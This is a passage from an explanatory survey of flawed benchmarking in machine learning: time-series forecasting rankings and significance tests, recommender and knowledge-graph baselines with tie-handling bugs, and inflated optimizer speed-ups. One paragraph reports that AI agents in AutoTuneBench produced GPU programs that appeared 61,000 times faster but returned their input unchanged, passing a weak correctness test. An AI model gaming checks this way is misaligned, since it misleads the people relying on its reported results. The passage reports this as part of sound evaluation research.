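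Averaging results before counting wins can also change how often a model appears to win. In the paper that introduced iTransformer, a summary table averaged results across the four ETT datasets and across forecast horizons. By that count, iTransformer won 71.4% of the comparisons. When Brigato and colleagues counted the results separately, it won 33.3%.

This happens because grouping turns several losses into one. Suppose a model wins on three of four unrelated datasets but loses on all four ETT datasets. It wins three of eight comparisons, or 38%. If the ETT datasets count as one, it wins three of five, or 60%. Grouping them is defensible, since ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain readings from the same transformer at different intervals, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. But a researcher who decides whether to group them after seeing the results can choose the option that favors the model.

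The largest change in ranking came from replacing the datasets. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested ten variants of six models on the seven standard datasets, and the channel-dependent Crossformer had the worst average rank, 8.14. They then tested the same variants on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which each variable strongly affects the others. Crossformer had the best average rank on these, 1.50. The channel-independent PatchTST, which had the best average rank on the standard datasets, 2.14, fell to 5.17. The tuning was equally thorough in both cases, so the rankings probably changed because models gain little from using relationships between variables in the standard datasets. Rankings on those datasets are therefore weak evidence about systems in which such relationships matter.

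Leaving a model out of a comparison can also change which one wins. BasicTS+ recommends linear models for data without clear patterns, but Brigato and colleagues note that the comparison behind this advice omitted PatchTST. In their own runs on Exchange, which BasicTS+ uses as an example of such data, PatchTST had a slightly lower error than DLinear at a horizon of 96 (0.0953 versus 0.0963). The difference is too small to show that PatchTST is better on such data, but it doesn't support the recommendation either.

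### The Friedman test and the sign test

Brigato and colleagues built a sixth model, iPatch, to show how a claim of superiority should be tested. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-best average MSE. Many papers would present a model with these results as the new state of the art.

The Friedman test asks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With k models and N datasets, the calculation starts from the rank that every model would have on average if all were equally good, which is (k + 1)/2, or 3.5 for six models. The statistic is

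12N ÷ (k(k + 1)) × the sum of each model's squared distance from (k + 1)/2

The average ranks in the preprint were 3.71 for both DLinear and iTransformer, 3.57 for TimeMixer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.43 for TimeXer and 3.07 for iPatch. Their squared distances from 3.5 add up to about 0.286. With 14 datasets and six models, the first part of the formula equals 4, so the statistic is 1.14. It needs to exceed about 11.1 to be significant at the 5% level, and it would have been 70 if the models had ranked in the same order on every dataset.

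The corresponding p-value is 0.95, meaning that if the six models were equally good, differences in rank at least this large would appear in 95% of such studies. This is no evidence that any model is best, but it doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because a test on 14 datasets can easily miss a modest difference. Ranks also ignore the size of a win, so iTransformer's large advantage on MotorImagery counts for no more than a lead of 0.001 on another dataset.

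The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each one wins. If they are equally good, each win is like a coin toss. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, and the preprint reports a p-value of 0.05 and calls the result significant. The exact two-sided p-value is about 0.057, slightly above the 5% threshold, because 940 of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 coin tosses contain at least 11 heads or at least 11 tails (470 each).

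This is before any correction for the number of comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, and the preprint tested all of them, so one pair could easily look unusual by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by 15, so a model would have to win on at least 13 of the 14 datasets.

The evidence that iPatch is better than iTransformer is suggestive at most. iPatch was designed to improve on iTransformer, so a researcher could have planned this one comparison in advance and predicted its direction, in which case the one-sided p-value would be 0.029. But the sign test also assumes that the datasets are independent, and the ETT datasets include two pairs that each come from a single electrical transformer. The result also depends on the measure, since iTransformer has the lower average MSE (0.570, against 0.604 for iPatch).

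TSLib, TFB and BasicTS+ rank models without such tests. TSLib averages errors, so a dataset like MotorImagery can determine the result, while TFB and BasicTS+ count wins.

### Design choices that a search leaves alone

In the position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2026, first released in December 2025), Moretti, Marisca and colleagues accept that uneven tuning and selective use of datasets can mislead. They argue that fixing both would not be enough, because complete models differ in many ways at once and readers cannot tell from a fair ranking which difference was responsible for the result.

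The clearest example concerns local parameters, which are numbers that a model learns separately for each series, such as one set for each electricity customer. A global model uses the same numbers for every series, and a hybrid model has both kinds. TimeMixer, unlike iTransformer, has local parameters in the step that rescales the data, but a reader of the paper would learn this only by checking the code.

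Moretti and colleagues removed the local parameters from TimeMixer and added some to iTransformer. The MSEs at a horizon of 96 were:

| Dataset | TimeMixer, hybrid | iTransformer, hybrid | TimeMixer, global | iTransformer, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Weather | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.170 |
| Traffic | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Solar | 0.366 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.197 |

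The original TimeMixer is hybrid and the original iTransformer is global. Because of this difference, TimeMixer has the lower error on Electricity (0.151 against 0.154) and Weather (0.164 against 0.170). When both models are hybrid or both are global, iTransformer wins on both datasets. A search over windows, learning rates, layers and widths would not have revealed this, because it does not change the local parameters.

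The original comparison is still a fair way to choose between complete programs, but it is misleading as evidence that processing data at several time resolutions works better than looking for relationships between variables. Adding local parameters does not always help. On Traffic, it raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435.

A weakness of these experiments is that they gave every model a 96-step window. The effect of local parameters might be smaller or larger if each model had the window that suits it best. The results add to the case for careful tuning, but they cannot show how much of a published gap would remain after both corrections.

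Testing the components themselves is one way to separate the effects. The *TimeRecipe* benchmark (2025) does this with more than 10,000 experiments on hundreds of combinations of common building blocks.

### A clear ranking in financial forecasting

Controlled comparisons can still find clear differences between models. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) tested nine models on hourly prices of 12 assets: four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices. Its 918 runs consisted of 270 search trials and 648 final runs across three seeds.

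ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and an average rank of 1.33. PatchTST was second with 2.00. Saidd used the Iman–Davenport test, a refinement of the Friedman test, and found very strong evidence that the models' ranks differed, equivalent to a Friedman statistic of about 156 out of a possible 192. The statistic for Brigato and colleagues was 1.14 out of a possible 70. After correction for multiple comparisons, 33 of Saidd's 36 pairs of models still differed significantly.

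The choice of model also mattered far more than the seed, accounting for 99.90% of the raw variance in error. This share fell to 68.33% when Saidd put the errors for each asset and horizon on a common scale and left out the LSTM. Seeds accounted for at most 0.04% in either case.

These findings count against the idea that differences between forecasting models are mostly random noise. They are weaker evidence against Brigato and colleagues, who attribute the differences more to settings and datasets than to seeds. Saidd's searches had only five trials each, and the window was fixed for all models, at 24 hours for the 4-hour horizon and 96 for the 24-hour one. Every seed then used the configuration the search had chosen. If five trials missed good settings for a model, its error would be high with all three seeds, and this would appear in the analysis as an effect of the architecture.

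The 24 combinations are also less varied than they seem, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, as do stock indices. This makes a consistent ranking more likely than it would be across electricity, weather and brain recordings, and it makes the significance tests look stronger than they are. ModernTCN may well be the best of the nine at this task with these settings, but the practical value of its lead is unclear, because the models on average predicted the direction of price changes correctly only 50.08% of the time.

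## Recommendation and knowledge graphs: weak baselines, faulty copies and tied scores

Recommendation and knowledge-graph completion models rank candidates, and their scores depend on where they rank the correct answer. A recommender ranks items such as films or products for a customer. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and a completion model ranks the possible answers when one part of a triple is missing.

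### Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank

Recall@k is the share of correct answers that appear in the top k positions. Suppose a researcher hides the last film that each of three people watched, and a model ranks the hidden films 1st, 4th and 20th. Two of the three films are in the top ten, so Recall@10 is 0.67. Many papers call this measure the hit rate when each test case has one correct answer.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank of each correct answer. For answers ranked 1st, 4th and 20th, it is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) ÷ 3 = 0.43. The first few positions matter most. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from 20th to 10th adds only 0.05. NDCG, another common measure, falls more slowly as the rank gets worse. With one correct answer, it equals 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third.

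### Neural recommenders against tuned simple methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They compared these with simple methods on the original tests, trying 35 settings for each simple method. One recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, and another takes short random walks through the network of people and items. Six of the seven neural models often lost to these simple methods.

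Some recommendation models did worse than even a single list of the most popular items shown to every user. On Epinions, a dataset of product reviews, that list included the correct item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural model called CMN. CMN's developers had not tested such a list.

Another model, SpectralCF, had a Recall@20 50% higher than the best simple method's on the MovieLens film ratings, but only with the training and test sets its developers published. Popular films dominated that test set far more than they would in a random sample. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits, SpectralCF scored 0.184, the popularity list 0.185 and the best simple method 0.291.

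The seventh model, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was smaller. On Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE had a Recall@50 of 0.414 against SLIM's 0.400, but SLIM was slightly ahead on NDCG@20.

The study ran a new hyperparameter search for the simple methods but mostly used published settings for the neural models. This could be unfair to the neural models, but probably only slightly, because their developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural models.

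Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Many researchers compared new models with NeuMF, a neural recommender from 2017, as if it were the state of the art. But SLIM, a linear model from 2011, beat NeuMF on MovieLens, and two simpler methods beat it on Pinterest data. A new model that beats NeuMF may therefore still be worse than SLIM.

### Rerunning matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M

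Many researchers tune their baselines and still get poor results from them. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, examined MovieLens 10M, a benchmark in which a model predicts how many stars people gave to films and is scored by root mean squared error. Their main baseline was matrix factorization, which describes each person and each film by a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating.

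Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of matrix factorization, one of the worst results on the benchmark. New methods had lowered the best error from 0.7815 to 0.7634 over about five years. When Rendle and colleagues set up the Bayesian version carefully, its error was 0.7633. They then lowered the error to 0.7485 by adding the time of each rating and information about who had watched what, mostly with techniques about a decade old.

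Significance tests had not revealed the weak baselines, because repeated runs of a poor setup give consistently poor results. One paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline. A hyperparameter search can also miss the problem if it leaves out choices that an experienced user would make without thinking, such as centering the data or shuffling it before training. Rendle and Koren had helped develop several of the methods they reran, so they had experience that most teams lack.

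The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, shows how much work a good baseline can take. Published errors for plain matrix factorization on the contest's leaderboard data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 as teams kept improving the same method. They did this because a lower error counted however they achieved it, whereas a better result for an old method is hard to publish.

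Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods might also improve on MovieLens 10M with more careful tuning, so their results don't establish that matrix factorization is the best method. But the results undermine the evidence that the newer methods had overtaken it.

### Five faulty copies of GRU4Rec

Tuning cannot correct errors in a baseline's code. GRU4Rec, a neural network from 2015, predicts which item a shopper will view next. It reads the items in a shopping session one at a time and updates a summary of the session, called the hidden state. The official code uses Theano, a discontinued software library, so other programmers wrote versions for newer libraries.

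Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, compared six of these copies with the official code, which Hidasi had helped to create. They excluded the copy in Microsoft's Recommenders collection because it was a different algorithm and too slow to rank a full catalog. They tested the other five on five datasets of shopping sessions, fixing only what stopped the code from running, and then repaired further bugs where they could. To measure the effect of missing features, they also ran the official code with those features switched off.

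The table shows how much lower Recall@20 was than with the complete official code. Each range covers the five datasets, and all results use the training objective that all five copies support.

| Copy | Official code without the missing features | Copy as downloaded | Copy after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 30–42% | 79–91% | 37–62% |
| GRU4Rec_Tensorflow | 32–44% | 43–94% | 32–49% |
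| Recpack | 1–14% | 9–51% | 6–42% |
| KerasGRU4Rec | 1–14% | 6–36% | 1–21% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 2–14% | 2–23% | no further repairs |

GRU4REC-pytorch had the most serious bugs. During training, it applied the step that turns scores into probabilities twice and at the wrong point, so it learned very slowly. It also failed to reset the hidden state correctly between sessions. On the Diginetica dataset, the official code had a Recall@20 of 0.487, or 0.297 without the features that GRU4REC-pytorch lacked. GRU4REC-pytorch scored 0.046. Fixing the resets at test time raised this only to 0.050, but fixing the training code raised it to 0.286. The missing features lowered recall by about 0.19 and the bugs lowered it by about 0.25, with the training bugs causing nearly all of that second drop.

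In GRU4Rec_Tensorflow, a badly chosen starting value in the training algorithm stopped the model from learning properly. Correcting it and making two smaller changes raised Recall@20 on the Coveo dataset from 0.038 to 0.195. In KerasGRU4Rec, the network size, learning rate and one other hyperparameter were hard-coded, so a user's hyperparameter search could not change them. When Hidasi and Czapp made them adjustable and changed the default optimizer, Recall@20 on the RetailRocket dataset rose from 0.315 to 0.394.

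The copy of GRU4Rec in Recpack, a toolkit for comparing recommenders, grouped sessions incorrectly and had one dropout setting instead of the original's two (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). Torch-GRU4Rec was nearly correct, apart from a typo that stopped it from running. Its main weakness, shared by all five copies, was that it lacked the option to describe an item with the same numbers both as part of the session and as a candidate.

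Some of the measured losses may come from tuning. Hidasi and Czapp ran 200 search trials per dataset with the complete official code and used the resulting settings for the copies. The copies might have done better with settings of their own, but that is unlikely to explain a loss of 90%.

A faulty copy of a baseline makes every method compared with it look better. On RetailRocket, the official GRU4Rec had a Recall@20 of 0.495, while Recpack's copy had 0.244. A new model that scored 0.350 would appear 43% better than GRU4Rec when it is actually 29% worse. Comparing new models with each other would not reveal the fault, because it doesn't change their order.

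Nobody knows how many published results this affects, because most papers do not specify which version of a baseline they used. Hidasi and Czapp have since released PyTorch and TensorFlow versions that they checked against the original.

### Tied scores in knowledge-graph completion

An error in evaluation code can also inflate the new method's score. When a model gives several candidates exactly the same score, their order depends on the sorting code. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so if the code puts the correct answer at the top of the list before sorting, that answer ranks above every candidate tied with it.

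Suppose ten candidates, including the correct one, tie for the highest score:

| Position of the correct answer among the ties | Reciprocal rank | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random (average) | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the correct answer is placed randomly among the tied candidates, each rank from 1 to 10 is equally likely, so the expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10. If the correct answer is always placed first among ties, a model that gave every candidate the same score would get perfect results.

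Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found this error in the code for several neural models. They became suspicious because some models improved greatly on earlier ones on one dataset but not on another. On FB15k-237 (a set of general facts), for example, ConvKB's published MRR was 22% higher than that of ConvE, an older network, but on WN18RR (relations between words) it was 42% lower.

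In one FB15k-237 example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers had the same score as the correct one. Across the test set, an average of 125 wrong answers tied with the correct one for ConvKB and 197 for another model, CapsE. Both networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This left 87% of the values at zero in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, compared with 41% in ConvE, which gave many candidates identical scores in ConvKB and CapsE.

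The MRRs on FB15k-237 were:

| Model | Published | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

With random placement, the three models with the best published results became the three worst. KBAT's score is the same under all three rules, so ties do not explain its fall. Its original code had leaked test-set facts into training, and Sun and colleagues fixed that before running it. On WN18RR, switching from top to random placement changed each model's MRR by at most 0.002.

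Sun and colleagues recommend placing the correct answer at random among candidates with the same score. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) places it last, arguing that random placement can still overestimate a model when there are only 50 wrong candidates. Under random placement, a model that gives all 51 candidates the same score does have an expected Recall@10 of 0.20. Placing the correct answer last reduces this to zero, but a model that assigns scores at random would still have an expected Recall@10 of 0.20, despite having no more predictive ability. The real problem therefore seems to be the small number of candidates. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) tested 13 methods and found that ranking against a small random sample gives misleading results.

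### The same error in group recommendation

Seven years later, Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, found the same error in models that recommend items to groups, such as friends choosing a film. The code for several recent models passes every score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This preserves the order in exact arithmetic, but with the usual 32-bit numbers any score above about 17 becomes exactly 1, so the best candidates can all tie. When they do, the test code lists the correct item first.

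Ma and Cheng replaced the tie rule with an exact average over all possible positions. If a candidates score higher than the correct item and t candidates tie, counting the correct one, its expected Recall@k is max(0, min(t, k − a)) ÷ t. They applied this to the same predictions and then retrained the affected models without the extra sigmoid. The Recall@1 figures for groups on CAMRa2011, a film dataset, were:

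| Model | Original code | Ties averaged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGGVAE | 0.932 | 0.061 | 0.227 |
| AlignGroup | 0.740 | 0.109 | 0.215 |
| ITR | 0.606 | 0.142 | 0.213 |
| ConsRec | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.221 |

Averaging over ties reversed the order of the four models. ConsRec, the oldest, had almost no ties on this dataset and so gained nothing from the error. After retraining, DGGVAE was first again, but only 0.002 ahead of CubeRec, an older baseline. On the other dataset, CubeRec came first.

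The sigmoid can also help a model learn. On the second dataset, removing it lowered ConsRec's Recall@1 from 0.615 to 0.490, and a different way of smoothing the training recovered the lost recall without creating ties. Ma and Cheng did not search for new settings after removing the sigmoid, so the retrained scores may understate what some models can do.

Simple scoring rules can produce even more ties than neural networks. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, scored beauty products on Amazon by whether they shared three attributes, such as being fragrance-free, with a customer's earlier purchases. Each test had one correct product and 30 others. With the correct product listed first, Recall@10 was 0.9997. When Guo and colleagues instead ordered ties by a code computed from the customer and product IDs, it fell to 0.353, slightly above the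 0.323 (10/31) expected from random guessing.

On MovieLens, a similar attribute score appeared to beat a simple popularity ranking, with an NDCG@10 of 0.838 against 0.590. With the new tie rule, the attribute score's NDCG@10 fell to 0.233, while the popularity ranking's stayed at 0.590.

### Tuning and reproducibility in 2025 and 2026

RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, has had a separate track for reproducibility papers since 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted 2 papers in the track's first year and 22 in 2025. The track grew partly because the conference began admitting datasets, tools and surveys in 2023, a change it partly reversed in 2026. Many of the studies extend earlier experiments instead of strictly repeating them, and they rely on the same few datasets as the rest of the field.

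Recent neural recommenders can still lose to simple methods. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined 13 papers on models that try to infer what a customer wants to achieve. They could run the code for five (38%), almost the same share as in the 2019 study, which two of the three researchers had also worked on. Each of the five models was less accurate than at least one tuned traditional method. One of the five, KGIN, took 33 hours to train on a fashion dataset and had a Recall@20 of 0.102. A nearest-neighbor method took less than three minutes and scored 0.122.

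All five papers kept the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers describing each person or item) fixed for at least some of their baselines, and one did so "for a fair comparison." This is the same mistake as giving every forecasting model a 96-step window.

Papers from 2026 vary in how fairly they compare methods. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) used the same data split and scoring code for every method but mainly kept each one's published settings. *VirtualMLE* (2026), which presents a system that uses a language model to tune recommenders, gave rival search methods deliberately large budgets of 729 and 500 configurations. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) allowed every algorithm 200 trials and averaged the results over 10 seeds. Some searches ended early because the algorithms were too slow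 on large datasets, so the slowest methods may have had less tuning than the rest.

In *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), tuning changed the order of established models. The paper introduces a model that uses one index for both search and recommendation, and compares it with six baselines that the developers retrained and tuned themselves:

| Baseline | Recall@20 with published settings | Recall@20 after tuning |
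|---|---|---|
| DIF-SR | 0.392 | 0.394 |
| FDSA | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| SASRecF | 0.376 | 0.385 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.358 | 0.369 |
| SASRec | 0.350 | 0.389 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.330 | 0.345 |

SASRec, a small Transformer from 2018, rose from fifth place to second. The new model's score of 0.374 beat only two of the baselines after they were tuned, as the paper openly reports. It would have beaten three of them with their published settings.

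These results also contain some evidence of real progress. After both models were tuned, SASRec was 0.02 ahead of the older GRU4Rec, while the standard deviations reported for two other models in the comparison were below 0.002. This lead is evidence of progress only if the GRU4Rec code was a faithful copy of the original. DIF-SR, from 2022, was 0.005 ahead of SASRec, but it also uses item attributes, so its lead may come from the extra information.

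Shehzad and colleagues also cite a study by Anelli and colleagues in which some complex graph-based recommenders beat extensively tuned traditional methods. Shehzad and colleagues' own results show narrower progress. On Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, the 2024 model BIGCF had a Recall@20 of 0.206, compared with 0.189 for DCCF, a 2023 model with the same purpose, but the simple random-walk method beat both with 0.245.

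## Optimizers claimed to train faster than a poorly tuned rival

An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters. Training a large language model is expensive, so a faster optimizer would be valuable, and many papers have introduced optimizers said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that much of this advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of AdamW. Researchers still dispute how much of it remains, partly because they disagree about what equal tuning means.

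### How an optimizer works

At each training step, the program measures the model's loss, or prediction error, on a batch of examples. It also calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

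If the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02. If the learning rate is too low, training takes more steps than necessary, and if it is too high, the parameters overshoot the minimum.

Momentum, a refinement of SGD, replaces the current gradient with a running combination of recent ones. Adam does this too, and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Muon, from 2024, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and rescales its update to be about equally strong in all directions.

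### How a small difference in loss becomes a large speed-up

Researchers usually express an optimizer's advantage as a ratio:

speed-up = training the baseline needs to reach a target loss ÷ training the new optimizer needs

If AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new optimizer needs 8 billion, the speed-up is 1.25×. Some papers count steps, compute or hours instead of tokens. Wen and colleagues trained AdamW for several different lengths, fitted a curve to the final losses, and used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. That way, they didn't have to train AdamW to exactly the same loss as each rival.

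Loss falls very slowly with more training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large speed-up. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Qiu who developed TFB), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates that a language model's loss is proportional to training compute raised to a power as small as −0.05. With that exponent, a model whose loss is 2% higher than a rival's needs about 1.5 times (1.02^20) as much compute to match it.

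Suppose a new optimizer is no better than the baseline, but a badly chosen learning rate leaves the baseline's loss too high. The new optimizer will still appear faster:

| Baseline's excess loss | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10× |
| 1% | 1.22× |
| 2% | 1.49× |
| 3.5% | 1.99× |

If the power were −0.1, an excess of 3.5% would produce a speed-up of only 1.41×.

Wen and colleagues found that several papers claiming a 2× speed-up had trained their AdamW baseline with the GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. In their own search on a slightly larger model, AdamW did best with a learning rate of 0.008.

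Tuning the baseline does not make a comparison fair if the training code is faulty. Sophia, another optimizer with a claimed speed-up of 2×, was compared with AdamW at a tuned learning rate. But the training code did not fully shuffle the data, and AdamW's best learning rate was much lower in that code than it is with shuffled data. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

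The choice of baseline matters just as much when researchers measure the speed of code. Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, studied AI agents that rewrite programs for graphics processors. The best version of one program ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times faster than the version the search actually started from. The remaining factor of 5.2 reflects how much slower the first draft was than that starting version.

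AutoTuneBench sends any speed-up above 10× to a human reviewer. This rule flagged the comparison with the first draft and two programs that seemed to be 61,000 times faster. Both programs were supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but they returned their input unchanged. The correctness test missed this because all its inputs were positive.

### The inclusion argument

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argue that an optimizer that can imitate another should never do worse than it once researchers have tuned both fully. They say that one optimizer includes another if, for any settings of the other, it has settings that bring its updates as close as desired to the other's. Momentum includes SGD, for example, because setting the momentum to zero turns it into SGD.

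Adam can imitate momentum through a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero:

Adam's step = learning rate × average recent gradient ÷ (typical gradient size + ε)

Suppose two parameters have typical gradient sizes of 0.001 and 0.1. With the default ε of 0.00000001, Adam divides their steps by numbers that differ by a factor of 100. With an ε of 100, it divides by 100.001 and 100.1, which are almost the same. If the learning rate is also about 100 times higher, Adam is practically the same as momentum.

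The argument holds only if researchers tune every setting that the imitation requires, including ε and the learning-rate schedule. Their search has to include the right values and run long enough to find them, and they have to compare the optimizers on the same measure they used for tuning. The argument also doesn't show which optimizer is better when neither can imitate the other, as with AdamW and Muon.

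Choi and colleagues tested the argument with 10 to 100 trials per optimizer on each task. Within the margin of error, no optimizer did worse than one it could imitate. Earlier studies had found otherwise, but they had tuned fewer settings. Wilson and colleagues, for example, reported in 2017 that Adam was less accurate than SGD. Choi and colleagues reproduced this result on an image-classification task with the original code. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all the optimizers had nearly identical error rates.

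*DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, tuned only the learning rate for its published baselines. On a separate image-classification task, Choi and colleagues found that Adam did worse than momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, but better when they tuned all the hyperparameters.

Most researchers leave ε at its default, but its best value varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, a variant of Adam called NAdam did best with an ε of 9,475.

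### Tuning on a small budget

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, object that many users lack the resources to find an optimizer's best settings. They count ease of tuning as part of an optimizer's merit and measure the result a user can expect from a given number of tuning trials. For 16 trials, they train many models with random settings, repeatedly draw 16 of the results, keep the best from each draw, and average those best results.

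At every tuning budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result across nine tasks. On the classification tasks, it did better on average than Adam with all four settings tuned, for budgets up to 16. The best SGD variants were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% at large ones. With a large budget, fully tuned Adam came within 2 to 3%.

These results are compatible with the inclusion argument. Fully tuned Adam includes Adam with default settings, so it should win given enough trials, but most trials in a short random search test poor combinations of settings. The two groups disagree about which comparison is useful. Choi and colleagues try to remove each optimizer's tuning shortfall, whereas Teja S and colleagues treat the shortfall that remains at a realistic tuning budget as a drawback of that optimizer.

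Neither team counted all of its tuning toward its budget. Choi and colleagues ran preliminary experiments to choose a search range for each task, a practice Teja S and colleagues criticize as unrealistic. But Teja S and colleagues chose their own ranges after broad searches on DeepOBS, the source of most of their test tasks, and did not count those searches either. They also limited ε to at most 1 and sampled it independently of the learning rate, so their search would rarely have found settings that make Adam behave like momentum.

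Even ten full training runs are too expensive for tuning the largest language models. Developers instead tune smaller models and transfer the settings to the large one, so a comparison of optimizers also depends on the rule used to transfer them.

### Eleven optimizers at four model sizes

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the common "Chinchilla" guideline of about 20 tokens of data per parameter.

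They began by tuning each optimizer on six combinations of model size and amount of data. AdamW had eight settings, including learning rate, weight decay and batch size. For each setting, they tried every value on a list while holding the others fixed, and adopted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. In six further combinations, they searched only the settings whose best value seemed to depend on model size or the amount of data.

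For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they predicted the best settings with formulas fitted to these 12 results. They then ran a full search for AdamW at that size, which lowered the loss by no more than 0.003. They did not report a similar check for Muon, so its predicted settings may have been less accurate. A search that changes one setting at a time can also miss two changes that help only when combined.

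No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and the similar optimizer SOAP, work on whole matrices of parameters. Their speed-ups were largest on the 130-million-parameter model, then fell to about 1.3× on the next two sizes and only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the Muon and AdamW models had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks, 66.98% and 67.15%.

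The SOAP paper claimed a 1.4× speed-up, closer to the measured value than most claims, and was among the few that had tuned the baseline separately. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer but about 0.1 for AdamW.

The ranking of the optimizers also depended on when they were compared. Training runs usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as it fell. A comparison halfway through can therefore favor an optimizer that will end with a higher loss.

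### Whether Muon's advantage shrinks with size

Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue that the speed-up shrinks only if researchers transfer the tuned settings badly to larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rate using theoretical rules called μP and made the weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. With these adjustments, Muon, SOAP and an older optimizer called Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

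The advantage soon disappeared when the team kept the settings constant across model sizes. When they instead changed Muon's settings with model size in a way that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. Here the new method was the poorly tuned one, so the comparison understated its advantage.

This may explain the small speed-up that Wen and colleagues found, because the only Muon setting they adjusted for model size was the learning rate. But the two studies also differ in that Qiu, Chen and colleagues processed much less text per training step and never trained on more than the Chinchilla amount of data.

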